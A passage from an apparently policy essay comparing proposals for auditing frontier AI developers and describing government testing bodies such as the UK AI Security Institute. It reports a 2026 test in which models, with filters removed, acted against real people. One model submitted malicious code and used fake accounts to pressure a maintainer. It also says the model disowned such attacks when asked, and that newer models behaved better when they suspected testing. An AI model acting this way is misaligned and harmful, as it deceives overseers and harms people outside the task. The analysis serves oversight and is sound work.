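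*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) combines regulatory markets with a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran, and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any standard. But businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could stop the sale of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield argues for starting with disclosure because a state cannot regulate models it has no information about.

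Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 gives the government the most power. His proposed law would make leading developers assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has set itself. The government could also block training that it considered too risky. Amodei had moved towards this position in June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory tests and audits and a ban on releasing any model that failed.

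Unlike Boeing's representatives, who were company employees with a public duty, resident evaluators would be outsiders with an employee's view of the company. They could notice things that nobody would think to put in a report, such as the message board that OpenAI's models improvised in May. But after a year in the same offices, they may come to see the company's problems as its staff do. Rotating them would help, but new evaluators would lack some of the knowledge that makes residents useful.

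The table sets the proposals against the five conditions.

| Condition | AVERI | Ball | Hadfield's regulatory markets | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the checker? | The company, on standard terms that stop it from shopping for a lenient auditor; AVERI wants other ways of paying explored | The laboratory, perhaps because its insurer insists | The company, from among licensed private regulators | The law would require the checks; Anthropic has so far brought in evaluators voluntarily |
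| What can the checker see? | Models, training, records of decisions, and staff in interviews | What it needs to verify the laboratory's own claims | What the private regulator demands of its clients | For resident evaluators, roughly what employees see |
| Who receives the findings? | The board and executives in full, regulators in some cases, and the public in summary | The public and the government | The private regulator, which answers to the government | The government would need them to decide whether to block training |
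| What follows a bad finding? | Mainly pressure from investors, insurers and customers, unless a law adds a penalty | The insurer can refuse cover | The private regulator can act against the developer, and the government against the regulator | The government can block training |

AVERI, Ball and Hadfield all leave the company some choice of who checks it, which the Gujarat reform took away. Brundage and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem, calling for urgent work on payment and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Amodei's plan has the most serious consequence, but a power to block training would need reliable evidence to work well. Assigned auditors and the power to block training would work better together, with the government assigning the auditors whose findings it will act on.

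Some of these authors have a professional or financial interest in audits. AVERI's proposal has several co-authors who work for organisations that test models or insure AI companies. Ball, one of these co-authors, discloses that he advises AVERI without pay and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. These links are a reason to ask for evidence like that from Gujarat before accepting that audits will work, though they do not make the authors wrong, and few people without such links know the field well.

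### What government testers do now

Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began work in November 2023, tests models, often before their release, for dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking and for ways around the developer's safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. AISI has also recruited leading technical staff, although it pays less than private companies.

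AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access has been under threat. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it aims to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards, rather than impose requirements on developers.

The American terms are similar. In 2024 the Commerce Department's testers, who have worked under several names since then, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The scheme came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies.

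Voluntary testing has led companies to change their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that it had fixed them within one working day. The same month, Anthropic reported that the American and British institutes had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of them in response. Both accounts come from the companies, but the companies had no commercial reason to invent these weaknesses.

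Companies also welcome findings like these, because fixing a flaw costs little and protects customers. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost the company far more, and a voluntary arrangement gives testers no power to insist that the company act on it. Testers may also be cautious about what they publish, since they need the company's permission to test its next model. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information.

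### The British test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI itself lost control of a test. It had given several models a security challenge to see how well they could hack, with some safety filters switched off. The models also had open internet access, as an attacker would, which made the test more realistic. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

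AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge. In ten of them, a model had acted on the internet against real people or organisations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

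In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm. Still, a member of the public who had never agreed to take part in a test had to deal with an attack that began in a government laboratory.

Both sides bear responsibility. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI admitted that its own design choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible. It had removed protections that ordinary users would have faced and had not replaced them with strong enough ones of its own. OpenAI had made much the same mistake earlier that month in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

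The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by then the institute had restricted internet access, begun to monitor tests while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic released two new models in September, before most of the testing had resumed, which shows the risk of relying on a single public tester.

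In October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why the model had behaved this way. When researchers replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. But when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A developer or auditor who only asked the model about its values would have got a reassuring answer. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. An outside checker will need to know whether these models have become safer or only behave better when they suspect a test.

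AISI disclosed its failure openly, and faster than many companies do. But it had written the rules for its tests, checked its own compliance and then investigated the incident itself, while Anthropic investigated its own model. American aviation handles accidents better, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes and can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. A similar body for AI would not have to run tests or approve models, so it would not be investigating its own work.

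### Objections to outside checks

Companies may capture the people who check them. Ball accepts that verifiers could become too lax, or could join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep out new competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, industry critic Karpf (2026) asked whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow down.

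Both criticisms are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the law, but they do not show that its proposals are bad. A government that assigned the auditors, paid them from a levy on the companies and had others repeat part of their work would be harder to capture than one that relied on what the companies volunteered. Capture is also a matter of degree. Some auditors still filed false reports under Gujarat's reformed system, but the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

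Companies worry that audits could cause leaks. An auditor who has seen how a company trains its models could tell a competitor, and each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another target. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The most sensitive documents could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read them under a strict agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share, but this is less convincing if the company's own model writes the summary, because the auditor would then have to trust the system it is examining. AISI's experience in July suggests that checkers who handle dangerous models need security as good as a developer's.

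The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign at random. Only a handful of organisations can examine a leading AI company in depth, and some of them already work for the companies. Random assignment achieves little if there are only three candidates and one has a conflict of interest. Ball expects AI to do much of the work, which would let a small staff do more but raises the question of who checks the AI. Central payment and repeated measurements would still help even if there were only a few auditors. Governments could also start with questions that require less expertise, such as whether a company ran the monitoring it promised.

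Those questions also have answers that someone else can verify. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney about ten days after the auditor. A second team could likewise check a developer's logs to see whether monitoring was on, or how many days the outside testers had. It could not verify a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" in the same way, because two careful, honest teams might disagree. Audits will therefore be more reliable on whether a company kept its commitments than on whether its models are safe.

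An audit may then give false assurance, because customers and politicians may read a favourable report as proof of safety. The German company that certified the French manufacturer PIP had never tested its breast implants. The levels and expiry dates in AVERI's proposal are meant to prevent this, though headlines are unlikely to mention that an audit was only at level one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, stresses that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, and Brundage and colleagues agree. The Forum, however, says companies do outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company.

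Finally, checks may protect established companies from new competitors. A thorough audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% at a start-up with sales of $50 million. Ball estimates that financial audits cost listed American companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, and he wants AI verification to be cheap enough for newcomers. A law could also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, although a small company with a very capable model could be dangerous too. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would instead slow the leading company most, because it would apply when a company had built a much stronger model, and it would give competitors time to catch up.
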